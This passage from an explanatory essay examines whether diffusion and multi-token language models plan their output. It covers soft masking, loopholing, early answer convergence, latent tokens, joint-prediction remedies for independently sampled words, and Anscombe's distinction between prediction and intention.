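The model has to be trained to use such mixtures. The network first processes a text with ordinary blanks, and the software builds the mixtures from the network's predictions. The network then processes the text again with the mixtures in place, and only this second pass counts toward the loss. When Hersche and colleagues continued training an existing diffusion model this way, the limit on λ rose from near 0 to close to 1 as the model learned to rely on its earlier predictions.

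Soft masking improved the small model's writing far more than its perplexity. When Hersche and colleagues trained the model from scratch with soft masking, its MAUVE score was 0.602, compared with 0.034 with ordinary blanks. The extra computation in training could explain part of the gain, but the score was still 0.596 when they halved the number of updates to compensate. Combined with ReMDM, soft masking scored 0.774, slightly above the next-token model.

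The benefit was less consistent in larger models. The table shows the percentage of Python problems that Dream-7B solved after fine-tuning with ordinary blanks or with soft masking. The number of steps is relative to the maximum length of the answer in tokens.

| Steps per token | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, soft | MBPP, ordinary | MBPP, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 32.3 |
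| 1/2 | 33.0 | 38.3 | 43.1 | 48.4 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

Soft masking improved results when the model filled in several tokens per step, but slightly worsened them when it filled in one token per step. A version of Dream specialized in code still improved slightly at one token per step. Hersche and colleagues also found that the method was most useful in the first fifth of the steps, when the model has few filled-in tokens to work from.

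*Lost in Interpolation* (2026) criticizes how soft masking mixes the vectors. A weighted average of the vectors for "door" and "window" may not represent "door or window" in the network, and it might resemble the vector for some unrelated word.

Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, carry forward the hidden state itself. They describe the standard procedure as hitting a "sampling wall". If a network gives two candidates 0.49 and 0.51, or 0.20 and 0.80, and the program draws the second one, the next step receives the same token in both cases and can't tell a close call from a clear preference. With loopholing, the input at each position is the vector for the current token or blank plus a rescaled copy of the last hidden state at that position:

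input = *E*(*z*) + LN(*h*)

*E*(*z*) is the vector for the token or blank, *h* is the hidden state from the previous step, and LN is the rescaling. The program still draws tokens at random. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) describes the hidden state as a side channel that supplements the tokens.

Loopholing lowered perplexity on a collection of web pages from 23.05 to 21.90. As with soft masking, the effect on the model's own writing was larger. Jo and colleagues measured how predictable the generated texts were to GPT-2 Large, an older next-token model, and found that perplexity fell from 109 to 49. They also tested the method on two puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers into a formula that produces a target result. A model with 85 million parameters solved 94.4 percent of the Countdown puzzles with four numbers, up from 86.5 percent, and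 63 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles, up from 47 percent. Training took about 30 percent longer. The researchers have tried the method only on fairly small models.

Better scores alone don't show that a model uses what it carries from step to step, because the changed training might have improved it in other ways. To test this, Jo and colleagues took a trained model and, while it was writing, replaced the carried state at regular intervals with one computed from the current text alone. The longer the state could build up between replacements, the better the text was. The network and its training were the same in every case, so the model must have been using information accumulated over many steps.

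Zhong, Fang and colleagues added a similar connection to LLaDA, which is much larger. The first layer receives the previous step's final hidden states and can draw on those of any position. With answers of up to 256 tokens, LLaDA's score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 78.6 to 83.5 percent. The connection required fine-tuning on worked reasoning problems, which may account for some of the gain. When the researchers trained only the new connection and left the rest of LLaDA fixed, the score rose to 80.1 percent. *MetaState* also leaves the original network fixed and surrounds it with small modules that update a separate memory at each step.

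These methods come closer to what practical knowledge would require than draft tokens do under exact checking, because a carried prediction concerns words not yet written and changes the probabilities of the words that are eventually written. It is less clear what role the prediction plays. A researcher could test this with soft masking by replacing "door" with "letter" in the mixture and checking whether the model then writes that the woman opens a letter. If it did, the carried candidate would be helping to determine the word. If the text only became less fluent, the candidate might be doing something more general, such as indicating that the blank needs a noun.

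Carrying predictions forward also gives the model information that a reader of its text lacks. With soft masking, "door" can influence the second step of the example although it never appears in the sentence, and someone who reads "She opened the window and waited" can't know this. To recompute what the model carried forward, a second copy of it would need every intermediate version of the text, including the blanks. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a next-token model can recompute its cache from the finished text.

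## Does a diffusion model settle its answer before writing it?

At every step, a masked diffusion model has a most probable candidate for each blank, including those near the end of the text. When the model solves a word problem, one of those later blanks will eventually hold the result. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how early the right answer becomes the top candidate for that blank. This often happens before the halfway point, when much of the working is still blank, but how often depends on the order in which the program fills the blanks. The word "know" in the title could also mean several things.

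### When the right answer first appears

Li and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K word problems and MMLU multiple-choice questions. At each step they recorded the top candidate for every position, whether or not the program was about to keep it. For runs that ended with the correct answer, they then found the first step at which the top candidates matched that answer.

The experiments compared two rules for filling in a 256-token answer to a word problem. One rule keeps the most probable candidates and completes the text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right. The other keeps candidates at random positions. Some runs also started with the word "Answer:" already placed near the end of the blank text. The table shows how many of the counted GSM8K runs had a match by each point.

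| Rule | After a quarter of the steps | After half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most probable first, with "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random positions | 88.5% | 97.2% |

According to the paper's summary, up to 97 percent of GSM8K cases and 99 percent of MMLU cases need only half of the steps. The GSM8K figure comes from filling positions in random order, and part of it follows from the procedure itself. After half of the steps, the program has filled half of the positions, so a one-token answer is already written in about half of the runs. The program can't change a token it has kept, so in runs that end correctly, an answer already written must be right. This alone would produce a match in about 50 percent of those runs by the halfway point and 25 percent by the end of the first quarter. The measured shares are much higher, so the model usually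 favours the right answer before the program writes it.

The two rules also select different problems. In a comparison with 128-token answers, LLaDA solved 63.8 percent of the GSM8K problems when it wrote at random positions and 71.3 percent when it wrote the most probable candidates first. The runs that count under the random rule therefore probably involve easier problems on average.

The model may also change its guess after first matching the right answer. On a multiple-choice question, a guess that kept changing among four letters would soon land on the right one by chance. Li and colleagues say that the answer tokens change much less often than the reasoning tokens, but they illustrate this with a single problem. In that problem, the right answer became the stable top candidate at step 119, or at step 88 with the added phrase.

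Knowing the answer to a problem also differs from knowing what one is going to write. Testing for the second means checking whether the model's early candidate matches its own final answer, right or wrong. Li and colleagues found that in runs ending with a wrong answer, the last change to the answer usually came in the final fifth of the steps. LLaDA therefore seems to settle early mainly when it can work out the right answer, whereas Anscombe's shopper can say what he is going to buy even if the purchase is foolish.

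### Stopping as soon as the answer looks settled

Li and colleagues used this result to make diffusion models faster. Their method, Prophet, compares the scores of the two best candidates at each position where the answer will go, and averages the difference:

*g* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ,₁ − *z*ᵢ,₂)

Here *m* is the number of answer positions, and *z*ᵢ,₁ and *z*ᵢ,₂ are the highest and second-highest scores at position *i*. When *g* reaches a threshold, the program fills every remaining blank with its top candidate and stops. On most tasks the threshold is 7.5 in the first third of the steps, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the last. A gap of 7.5 means the best candidate is about 1,800 times as probable as the next one, and a gap of 2.5 means it is about 12 times as probable.

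For this to work, the position of the answer must be known in advance. Li and colleagues write a phrase such as "The answer is" into the text beforehand, with blanks before it for the working and after it for the result. In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, and in a programming task it is the body of the function. They argue, correctly, that the phrase fixes where the answer goes but not what it is, and they use the same phrase when they run the full procedure for comparison. But a person has still decided that the text will end by stating a result. With the usual rule, the phrase tripled the share of answers that appeared by the halfway point.

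The table shows accuracy with all the steps and with early stopping, and how many times fewer steps the program needed.

| Task | LLaDA, full → early | Fewer steps | Dream-7B, full → early | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.1 → 77.9 | 1.63× | 75.3 → 75.2 | 1.71× |
| MMLU | 54.1 → 54.0 | 2.34× | 67.6 → 66.1 | 2.47× |
| HumanEval | 30.5 → 30.5 | 1.20× | 54.9 → 55.5 | 1.44× |
| Sudoku | 35.0 → 38.0 | 2.46× | 89.0 → 89.0 | 3.40× |

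On GSM8K, LLaDA stopped after about 160 of its 256 steps. However, it scored 76.2 percent with a fixed budget of 128 steps, so it can skip half the steps on these problems without any check that the answer has settled. The savings on code were small. Li and colleagues suggest that the method stops later when an answer depends on the reasoning before it.

The convergence figures exclude runs in which a right answer later changed to a wrong one. Another of their experiments shows that this can happen often. When LLaDA could write anywhere in a 128-token text, it solved 33.1 percent of the GSM8K problems with the full procedure and 52.2 percent with early stopping. So for at least 19 percent of the problems, stopping early produced the right answer and continuing did not. With blocks of 32 tokens, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

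### An answer that comes before its working

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, and LLaDA has to find the total. Halfway through generation, its text already ends with "The answer is 3", but the positions that will later read "2 / 2 = 1" are still blank. The model can't have reached 3 by reading that calculation, so the finished text, which looks like a derivation, doesn't record how the model found the answer. Either the network did the sum in its layers or it made a lucky guess.

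The working could still have a purpose. A teacher who already knows the total may write out the steps for her class, choosing them because they lead to it. Once "3" is on the page, LLaDA can use it when filling the earlier blanks, so the answer may shape the working. This would resemble the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen looked for in next-token models, except that the model could read the target word, which is already written, instead of representing it internally. If the answer were wrong, LLaDA might fit the working to it.

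A theoretical result helps explain why early answers are so common when blanks are filled in random order. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, consider an idealized model that fills blanks this way and predicts each one perfectly. Sometimes the answer's position will come first. The model must then give the right probabilities before any working has been written, so it has to solve the whole problem in one pass through the network. Svete and Sabharwal prove that such a model can compute only what a single pass can compute, however long its text is.

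Real models don't predict perfectly, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to LLaDA. But it suggests that the problems LLaDA solves in random order are largely ones it can solve with little written working. A model that can choose which positions to fill first can write the easy steps and then use them. If it needs those steps to find the answer, it can't settle the answer before writing them. This may be one reason the share of early answers is so much lower when the program writes the most probable candidates first.

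### Do unwritten words help to choose the written ones?

A candidate that Li and colleagues read off at an early step might have no influence on the rest of the text. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether such predictions have an influence. Suppose the program is about to fill the first blank in "She opened the □ and □". The network also computes a hidden state and a prediction for the second blank, and its prediction for the first blank can use that hidden state. He and colleagues call the second blank a latent token, because the network predicts it at this step but the program doesn't fill it in.

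They first trained a model in which each blank can draw only on visible tokens and on itself. It scored 68.1 percent on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 80.2 percent for a standard diffusion model, and 71.5 percent on logic puzzles about who owns what, compared with 96.9 percent. It also processed about half as many tokens as the standard model.

Those were two separately trained models. He and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in which they varied the number of latent tokens in one trained model. They ordered the blanks so that each could draw on the blanks ahead of it but not on those behind it. They could then change how many blanks the next one to be written drew on by moving others ahead of it, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose with the number of latent tokens in most settings, but a model trained directly on partly filled Sudoku puzzles benefited little. For ordinary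 text, they used Sahoo and colleagues' model, and the perplexity of its writing fell from about 48 to 40 as they added latent tokens, compared with 36.5 for a standard diffusion model.

Extra blanks also give the network more room to compute, which might help even if it predicted nothing there. He and colleagues tested this by training models to write 36-by-36 Sudoku boards from left to right, with blanks after the next token. Adding more blanks improved the boards when training scored the predictions at all of them, but made the boards worse when it scored only the next token. The blanks therefore seem to help because the network has learned to predict something at them.

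This is good evidence that predictions about unwritten text help to determine what a model writes, because the output changes with the number of blanks the network can use, even when the network and the visible tokens stay the same. It doesn't show that the network used any particular prediction, since removing blanks removes everything in them. Sudoku is also a special case, because the puzzle determines the right digits in advance, whereas a writer has to decide how a sentence ends. Considering whether a neighbouring cell could hold a 7 helps to rule out a 7 in this one, but it doesn't change which digit is right.

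In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states at the blanks more directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features much like those that Hanna and Ameisen got from transcoders. They trained separate autoencoders on the hidden states at blanks and at visible tokens, in both LLaDA and Dream-7B. A language model then described each feature based on texts in which the feature was active, and another checked whether the description predicted where else the feature would be active. Wang and colleagues conclude that people can interpret many of these features.

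They also added features to the hidden states while the models were writing. In LLaDA, they did this only at the blanks, at each of 30 steps. In one of the deeper layers, adding features learned from blanks raised a score for the presence of the intended concept by 0.21 out of a possible 1. A similar intervention in Llama 3, a next-token model, raised it by 0.17. The larger rise in LLaDA may come from adding the feature again at every step. Still, changing the hidden states at the blanks does change what the model writes. This result doesn't establish whether the features the model produces on its own have the same effect.

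Wang and colleagues compared three orders of filling in blanks by measuring how much the strongest features at a blank overlapped from one step to the next. When the program chose positions at random, the features changed relatively little during the run. When it favoured positions where the model's predictions were more certain, they changed considerably and then stabilized. Stable features may mean that the model has settled on a word, but a blank could also keep the same features because the model predicts only that a noun belongs there, or because it has no definite prediction.

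### Plans from another model

*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) argues that diffusion models have a coordination problem. A next-token model can fit each word to all the words before it, but a diffusion model starts on distant parts of the text at once, so at first those parts have no generated text to be consistent with. If diffusion models already planned well, giving them a plan from another source should not help them much.

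St Sauver had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable next-token model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the correct answer. He put each plan in the prompt, where LLaDA could use it from the first step. He gave the same plans to Llama 3.1 8B, a next-token model of similar size. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Task | LLaDA alone | With plan | Llama alone | With plan |
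|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

The plans helped LLaDA about twice as much as Llama on word problems, and far more on programming, but not on competition mathematics or number puzzles. Part of the difference on word problems may reflect LLaDA's lower starting score. To check this, St Sauver tested a compressed version of Llama that initially scored 73.2 percent. It gained 7.1 points from the plans, still less than LLaDA's 11.6. This supports the coordination hypothesis for some tasks, although the compressed model sometimes repeated itself, which lowered its score with plans.

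LLaDA did not benefit from its own plans, scoring 74.9 percent when it wrote a plan before solving the problem. Plans from Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its score slightly, to 74.0 percent. Claude's plans did raise the score, but a good plan from Claude also contains some of Claude's understanding of the problem. The gain could therefore mean that LLaDA is bad at coordinating its words, but it may also be unable to find the right method.

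Plans with a wrong method lowered the score to 59.3 percent. The numbers in a plan also seem to matter a good deal. Correct plans scored 86.9 percent, while plans with altered numbers scored 74.5 in the same experiment, close to the score without a plan, so altering the numbers removed the whole benefit. St Sauver concludes instead that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers, because altering them left the score close to the one without a plan.

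He also classified 169 of the word problems that LLaDA got wrong when it was given a plan. In 100 of them, the plan was right but LLaDA made a mistake in carrying it out, and in 27 the plan misled the model. He found no case in which LLaDA ignored the plan. The 100 failures look like Anscombe's mistakes in performance, even if LLaDA didn't write the plan, since the shopper's list has the same role when his wife wrote it. But LLaDA has to read the plan, so it doesn't know the plan without observation. It also has no evident way to reject a bad plan, whereas a shopper can refuse to buy something he thinks is a mistake.

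### Drifting back to left to right

Sun, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work*, doubt that masked diffusion models look far ahead at all. The team, from the company WhaleTech.ai, argues that predictions get vaguer with distance from the visible text. Suppose that, when a model knows all the words before a blank, its best candidate has a probability of *a* and its second best has *b*. Suppose also that each possible word favours a different successor. Then a word can be the favourite at one blank only if one particular word stands at the blank before it. If *m*ₙ is the highest probability at the *n*th blank after the prompt, it follows that:

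*m*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *a* *m*ₙ + *b* (1 − *m*ₙ)

The values that Sun and colleagues use to model LLaDA give *a* as about 0.70 and *b* as about 0.14. The upper limit on the best candidate's probability is then 0.70 at the first blank, 0.53 at the second and 0.44 at the third, and it levels off at about 0.32. They admit that their assumptions are strong, but when they averaged LLaDA's actual probabilities over four sets of 100 questions, the averages fell steeply over the first 15 blanks and levelled off below 0.32.

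At distant blanks, the top candidate is often a common word or a comma. In one example, LLaDA's first guesses begin with jumbled relevant words such as "perceive" and "reality", continue with dozens of commas, and finish with tokens that mark the end of the text. Commas are a sensible guess when a model can't predict what will be there, so they don't show that it has a plan. The probabilities rise again near the end only because the model predicts that the text will be over by then.

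Sun and colleagues conclude that a program that always writes the most probable candidate will usually fill the blanks one at a time from left to right, so the model would write almost like a next-token model. The main exception they describe is a run of end-of-text tokens that starts at the last position and works backward, fixing the length of the text too early. They don't measure how often either pattern occurs. Li and colleagues' results suggest that LLaDA benefits from a left-to-right order. Its accuracy on word problems was 71.3 percent with blocks of 32 tokens written from left to right, but 33.1 percent when it could write anywhere.

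On puzzles, a freer order works better than left to right. A diffusion model from He and colleagues solved 80.2 percent of their Sudoku puzzles when it wrote its most probable candidates first, but only 12.1 percent when it wrote in random order. They also trained a left-to-right model to predict all the remaining tokens, and it solved 53.6 percent. The left-to-right model did better than random-order diffusion on three of four tasks, so looking ahead doesn't require an unusual writing order. But the clues in a Sudoku can make a cell in the last row the easiest to fill first, so Sun and colleagues' claim that left to right is the best order in general doesn't hold for such tasks.

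They also assume that a blank gives the model no information beyond its position. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that blanks help each other, but the two can both be right. A perfect predictor could ignore the other blanks because they add no evidence about the missing words, while a real network can still use those positions to compute what the visible tokens imply.

Sun and colleagues' account of distance is also compatible with Li and colleagues' results. The phrase Li and colleagues added puts visible text directly next to the blank for the answer, where Sun and colleagues would expect sharper predictions. When the program fills blanks at random positions, it soon scatters visible tokens throughout the text, so few blanks remain far from one. With neither the added phrase nor random positions, only about a quarter of the right answers appeared by the halfway point.

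The remaining difference is mostly in the kind of text. Li and colleagues studied tasks whose prompts largely determine the right answer, and they say that in open-ended writing a model may not settle until late. A request for a story about a woman in a stuffy room doesn't determine how she gets out. A human author can know that the woman will leave through the window because the author has decided it. An early answer to a word problem doesn't show that a diffusion model can make that kind of decision.

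## Do separate predictions of each word amount to a planned sentence?

A writer who decides that a woman will leave through the window also decides, roughly, which words will go together. A model with parallel heads has no output that expresses such a decision, because a program that writes directly from the heads draws each word independently. Likewise, the words that a diffusion model fills in during one step are drawn independently, although their positions can share information inside the network.

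In the earlier example, "He moved to" continues equally often with "New York" and "Los Angeles", so the best prediction at each position gives its two possible words one half each. But if the program draws both words at once, it gets these results:

| | "York" | "Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
| "New" | 25% | 25% |
| "Los" | 25% | 25% |

Half of the time, the man moves to "New Angeles" or "Los York".

A probability for one position is a marginal probability, and a probability for a whole combination is a joint probability. The correct joint probabilities here are one half for each real city and zero for the other two pairs. The marginals leave out the mutual information between the words, which is one bit here: the separate uncertainties add up to two bits, but the pair has only one. For any number of words, the formula is:

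*C*(*Y*|*X*) = Σᵢ *H*(*y*ᵢ|*X*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

*X* is the visible text, *Y* is the group of words that the model fills in together, and *H* is uncertainty. *C* is called total correlation, and for two words it equals their mutual information. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a model which predicts all the words separately in one step must differ from the true distribution by at least *C*, however well it has learned. The paper extends this result to several steps, where the unavoidable error is the sum of the total correlations within each step. This error falls to zero when the model writes one word at a time.

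Predicting each word separately can produce ungrammatical phrases even without random sampling. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin, 2026) uses the phrases "I am", "he is" and "she is" as an example. If these occur 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time, sampling each word separately produces an ungrammatical pair 48 percent of the time. Choosing the most probable word at each position gives "I is", because "I" is the most common first word and "is" is the most common second word.

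When the main model checks draft tokens exactly, mistakes like "New Angeles" only slow generation down, because the model would reject "Angeles" after "New". A standard diffusion program keeps both words.

### "Danke Dank"

Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem with their parallel translation model in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*. In their example, "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank", but a model that chooses each word separately can't allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". They compare such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen.

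Their model therefore first predicts how many German words each English word will produce, then uses these numbers to write all the German words. They describe the numbers as a sentence-level "plan". The plan rules out many bad combinations, but it can still leave more than one option. Both German versions of "Thank you" have two words for "Thank" and none for "you", so the plan doesn't determine which one to write.

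Gu and colleagues also replaced the human translations in the training data with those of a next-token model, which always translates a given sentence the same way. This raised the score by around 5 BLEU points. In one English–German comparison, their final model scored 26.5 and was about 16 times as fast as a next-token model that scored 29.7. When they generated 100 candidate translations and had a next-token model pick the best, the score rose to 28.2, but the system was only 2.4 times as fast.

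### What parallel writing costs

Kang and colleagues measured the cost with simple operations on lists, such as a queue of customers. Copying or reversing a list has a total correlation of zero, because the prompt determines every name. Shuffling it does not, because each name may appear only once and the model has to choose an order. Their formulas give the chance that an ideal model produces a valid shuffle:

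| Names in the list | One per step | Two per step | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 24.6% | 0.04% |

Another task is to replace one randomly chosen name in the list. With four names, each position has a 75 percent chance of staying the same. If the program fills each position with its most probable name, it returns the original list. That list must be wrong because one name had to change, even though the program predicted the correct probabilities for each position.

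Real models behaved similarly. When LLaDA 1.5 wrote one token at a time, it was nearly perfect at replacing a random name but got less than half right when it had to replace the name at a given position. When it wrote more tokens per step, replacing a random name quickly became the harder task. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on both tasks to nearly 100 percent when the model wrote one token at a time, but accuracy on random replacement still fell when it wrote in parallel. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed lists almost perfectly but failed more often at shuffling them as they grew longer. Next-token models did better at shuffling than at reversing.

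Separate predictions can therefore agree on a word problem or a Sudoku without the model having chosen anything, but they fail at shuffling, which requires a choice.

High confidence in each prediction doesn't show that the predictions agree with one another. Owodunni and colleagues let models accept any extra byte they had predicted with a probability of at least 0.9. Independent heads had 58 to 65 percent of their bytes accepted, compared with 46 to 52 percent for the researchers' own single head, yet they wrote worse text at similar speeds. The researchers attribute this to the heads' independence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their own head also predicts the bytes of a segment before the program picks any of them.

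### Making the words fit

Predicting the joint probabilities directly would address this, but the number of combinations is enormous. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) notes that two tokens need a probability for every possible pair. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 10 billion numbers.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, use a more compact method. They multiply the network's separate probabilities by those of a small additional model that has learned which tokens go together. The additional model is built from mixtures, which in the simplest case look like this:

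*P*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *P*ₖ(*x*) *P*ₖ(*y*)

For the two cities, one component would give "New" and "York" a probability of 1, the other would do the same for "Los" and "Angeles", and each would have a weight of one half. The words are independent within a component, but the mixture never produces "New Angeles". With 64 steps, this method raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 34.0 to 56.4 percent.

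In that method, the additional model's weights are the same for every prompt. *Learning to Couple* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a limitation, using a line of code that sorts a list and picks an item. To return the largest number, a program can sort in descending order and take the first item, or sort in ascending order and take the last. To return the smallest, it needs the opposite pairings. If both solutions are equally common, the separate probabilities of each sort order and each item are one half for both requests, so you can't tell from them which number the program should return. Shao and colleagues let the network adjust the weights of the mixture to suit the prompt, and train both parts together. At about the same accuracy, their method was 2.95 times as fast on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.02 times as fast on the MBPP programming exercises.

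Most other remedies bring back some sequential order. DeepSeek's extra module receives "New" before it predicts "York". *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives "Los Diego" as a typical error, and restores an order among the words by controlling what each prediction can draw on. Another remedy is to fill only the blanks whose best candidate is more than 50 percent likely or, if there are none, the one blank with the likeliest candidate. Kang and colleagues show that an ideal model with this rule always shuffles the names correctly, because it writes them one at a time.

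A more selective approach fills blanks together only if they depend little on each other. *DAPD* (2026) estimates this dependence from the network's attention between positions. If one blank might be "France" and another "London", the program should fill them at different steps.

However, attention may be a poor guide. Berrayana, Malon and colleagues tested a related method called DOS in *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). DOS first fills the blank that attends most to visible text. The researchers filled one blank per step, so the table compares orders of writing and doesn't measure the accuracy lost by writing in parallel. It shows the percentage of word problems solved and of Sudoku cells filled correctly.

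| Order | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, Sudoku | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 77.0 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 49.4 |
| DOS | 77.0 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 49.4 |
| DAPD | 65.1 | 34.6 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| Clearest favourite first | 64.4 | 39.3 | 81.1 | 70.3 |

DOS matched left-to-right writing because it almost always chose the next blank on the right. Berrayana and colleagues explain that attention in the first layer tends to favour nearby tokens, so DOS usually picks the blank next to the visible text.

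The order in which a model fills in words matters. In one word problem about the price of clothes, LLaDA filled in the results of two multiplications before the numbers to be multiplied. It wrote 49 and 67 instead of 49.50 and 67.50, and got the total wrong. When the researchers made it fill in the numbers first, it got everything right.

### A forecast without a choice

A set of separate forecasts can therefore be as accurate as possible even though nothing has selected a particular sentence. Anscombe's shopper could not use a list that gave even odds to butter and margarine in one place and to bread and crackers in another. Predicting more words, or predicting them earlier, still doesn't select a sentence.

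Predicting words jointly closes only part of the gap between separate predictions and a planned sentence. If a model assigns a probability of one half each to "New York" and "Los Angeles", and zero to every other pair of words, its prediction correctly captures which words belong together but leaves open which city the man moves to. The prediction may still determine that he moves to a large American city, which could be enough to count as a plan if we describe what the model is writing broadly.

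Separate predictions can also express a definite choice, if the network puts all its probability on one combination. If the first position gives "New" a probability of 1 and the second does the same for "York", independent draws always produce "New York". Gushchin and colleagues train diffusion models to move in this direction. Their loss for a group of blanks is:

*L* = (1 − *p*^α) / α

Here *p* is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, which rewards accurate marginals. At α = 1, the model does best by predicting the single most common combination. Values in between can preserve several options that fit together. In the pronoun example, α = 0.5 allows "he is" and "she is" but drops "I am".

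They trained a small model this way on Python solutions to word problems and tested it on GSM8K. With only four passes through the network, it solved 34.6 percent of the problems, while a standard diffusion model with the same sampling method solved 4.2 percent. A copy of their model that continued training with a much weaker version of the loss solved 8.1 percent. So separate outputs don't prevent a model from committing to one answer. This reduces variety, though, since a model that always writes "New York" no longer reflects how often people move to Los Angeles.

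### Could the hidden state contain the combination?

The network may also represent something that its outputs leave out. All the heads use the same hidden state, which could contain the information that "New" goes with "York" even though no head can express it. Li, Shao and colleagues argue that diffusion models have learned such dependencies, because LLaDA writes real city names when it fills in one word at a time, even though it mixes them up when it fills in the words in one step.

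But in that case LLaDA receives "New" as input before it predicts "York", so the prediction shows only that LLaDA's weights contain the connection. It doesn't show that the hidden states contained the connection before "New" was in the text. The gains from the additional model don't show this either, because that model has learned the pairings itself.

A model can predict each word's probabilities accurately without having planned a sentence. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) describes a sequence of seven digits, each 0 or 1. The first four are random. The last three repeat the first three if the fourth is 1, and swap their 0s and 1s if it is 0. Once the first three digits are known, only two of the 16 combinations of the remaining four can occur, but each remaining digit, taken separately, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Parallel heads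 can therefore give every remaining digit the correct probabilities from a hidden state that has lost the first three digits entirely.

Ahn and colleagues' own training method penalises such forgetting. A small module predicts each later token from the hidden state and the true tokens in between, but it has no access to the earlier text. The hidden state therefore has to contain whatever connects the later tokens to the earlier ones. They tested this on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a centre and the model has to write the path to a given end point. Their model solved puzzles with two paths of five or ten points and with five paths of five points, while a model with parallel heads solved only the smallest of these. On ordinary web text, the new method made next-token predictions slightly worse, and they call their results preliminary.

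A hidden state can't contain the outcome of a random draw that hasn't happened yet, but an experiment could look there for information about which words would go together.

The sorting example would suit such an experiment because the separate probabilities are the same for both requests. A researcher could save a multi-token model's hidden state just before the model writes the sorting order, then train a probe to use this state and the word "descending" to predict which item comes next. If the probe failed, that would suggest the state lacks the pairing. Success would be ambiguous, since the state might contain only a copy of the word "largest", and the probe could work out the rest from that.

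The researcher could therefore also intervene, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes. She would leave the request for the largest number in the prompt, replace the saved state with one from a request for the smallest, and fix the next word as "descending". If the model then takes the last item instead of the first, the state helps determine how the words combine. If it still takes the first item, it probably works out the combination by going back to the request once the sorting order is in the text.

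## Is a prediction of one's own output an intention?

A model could predict its whole next sentence, with all the words fitting together, and still only be forecasting what it will write. When people talk about their own futures, the same sentence can express a forecast or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, a university handout, gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". A nervous student who says this is estimating her chances, while a student who plans to hand in a blank paper to annoy her parents is saying what she intends to do.

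Anscombe thinks people recognize this difference easily, but that their intuition doesn't explain it. Looking inward for a special experience of intending doesn't explain it either. She again uses the question "Why?" to draw the distinction. The nervous student would answer with evidence, such as her earlier marks, while the other would say what she hopes to achieve. The question still applies if someone answers "for no particular reason", so an intention doesn't need a further purpose.

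An intention can also conflict with a prediction about the same act. Anscombe considers cases in which someone says "I am not going to" to express an intention and "I am going to" to express a belief about the same act. For example, a smoker may intend not to smoke at a party but expect that she will. If she does smoke, she predicted correctly but did not do what she intended. Similarly, a draft head might correctly predict that a model will repeat itself, but that prediction would hardly be a plan to repeat itself.

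### Is intending a kind of believing?

Many philosophers think an intention includes a prediction. People normally express an intention by saying "I am going to", and Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. Cognitivists explain this by claiming that intending to do something is at least partly believing one will do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman regards intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations". On his view, people want to know what they are doing, so someone who expects to walk home has a motive to do so.

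Michael Bratman objects that this motive would also make people fulfil expectations they don't intend to fulfil. If I expect to trip over a step, my desire for self-knowledge should make me trip. Donald Davidson objects that reasons for intending to do something usually differ from reasons for believing one will do it. For example, the pleasure of a walk is a reason to go for one, but it isn't evidence that I will.

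Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. On this view, my expectation of tripping is not an intention, because it rests on evidence. But the view also implies that people can rationally believe something about the future on grounds other than evidence, which many philosophers would deny.

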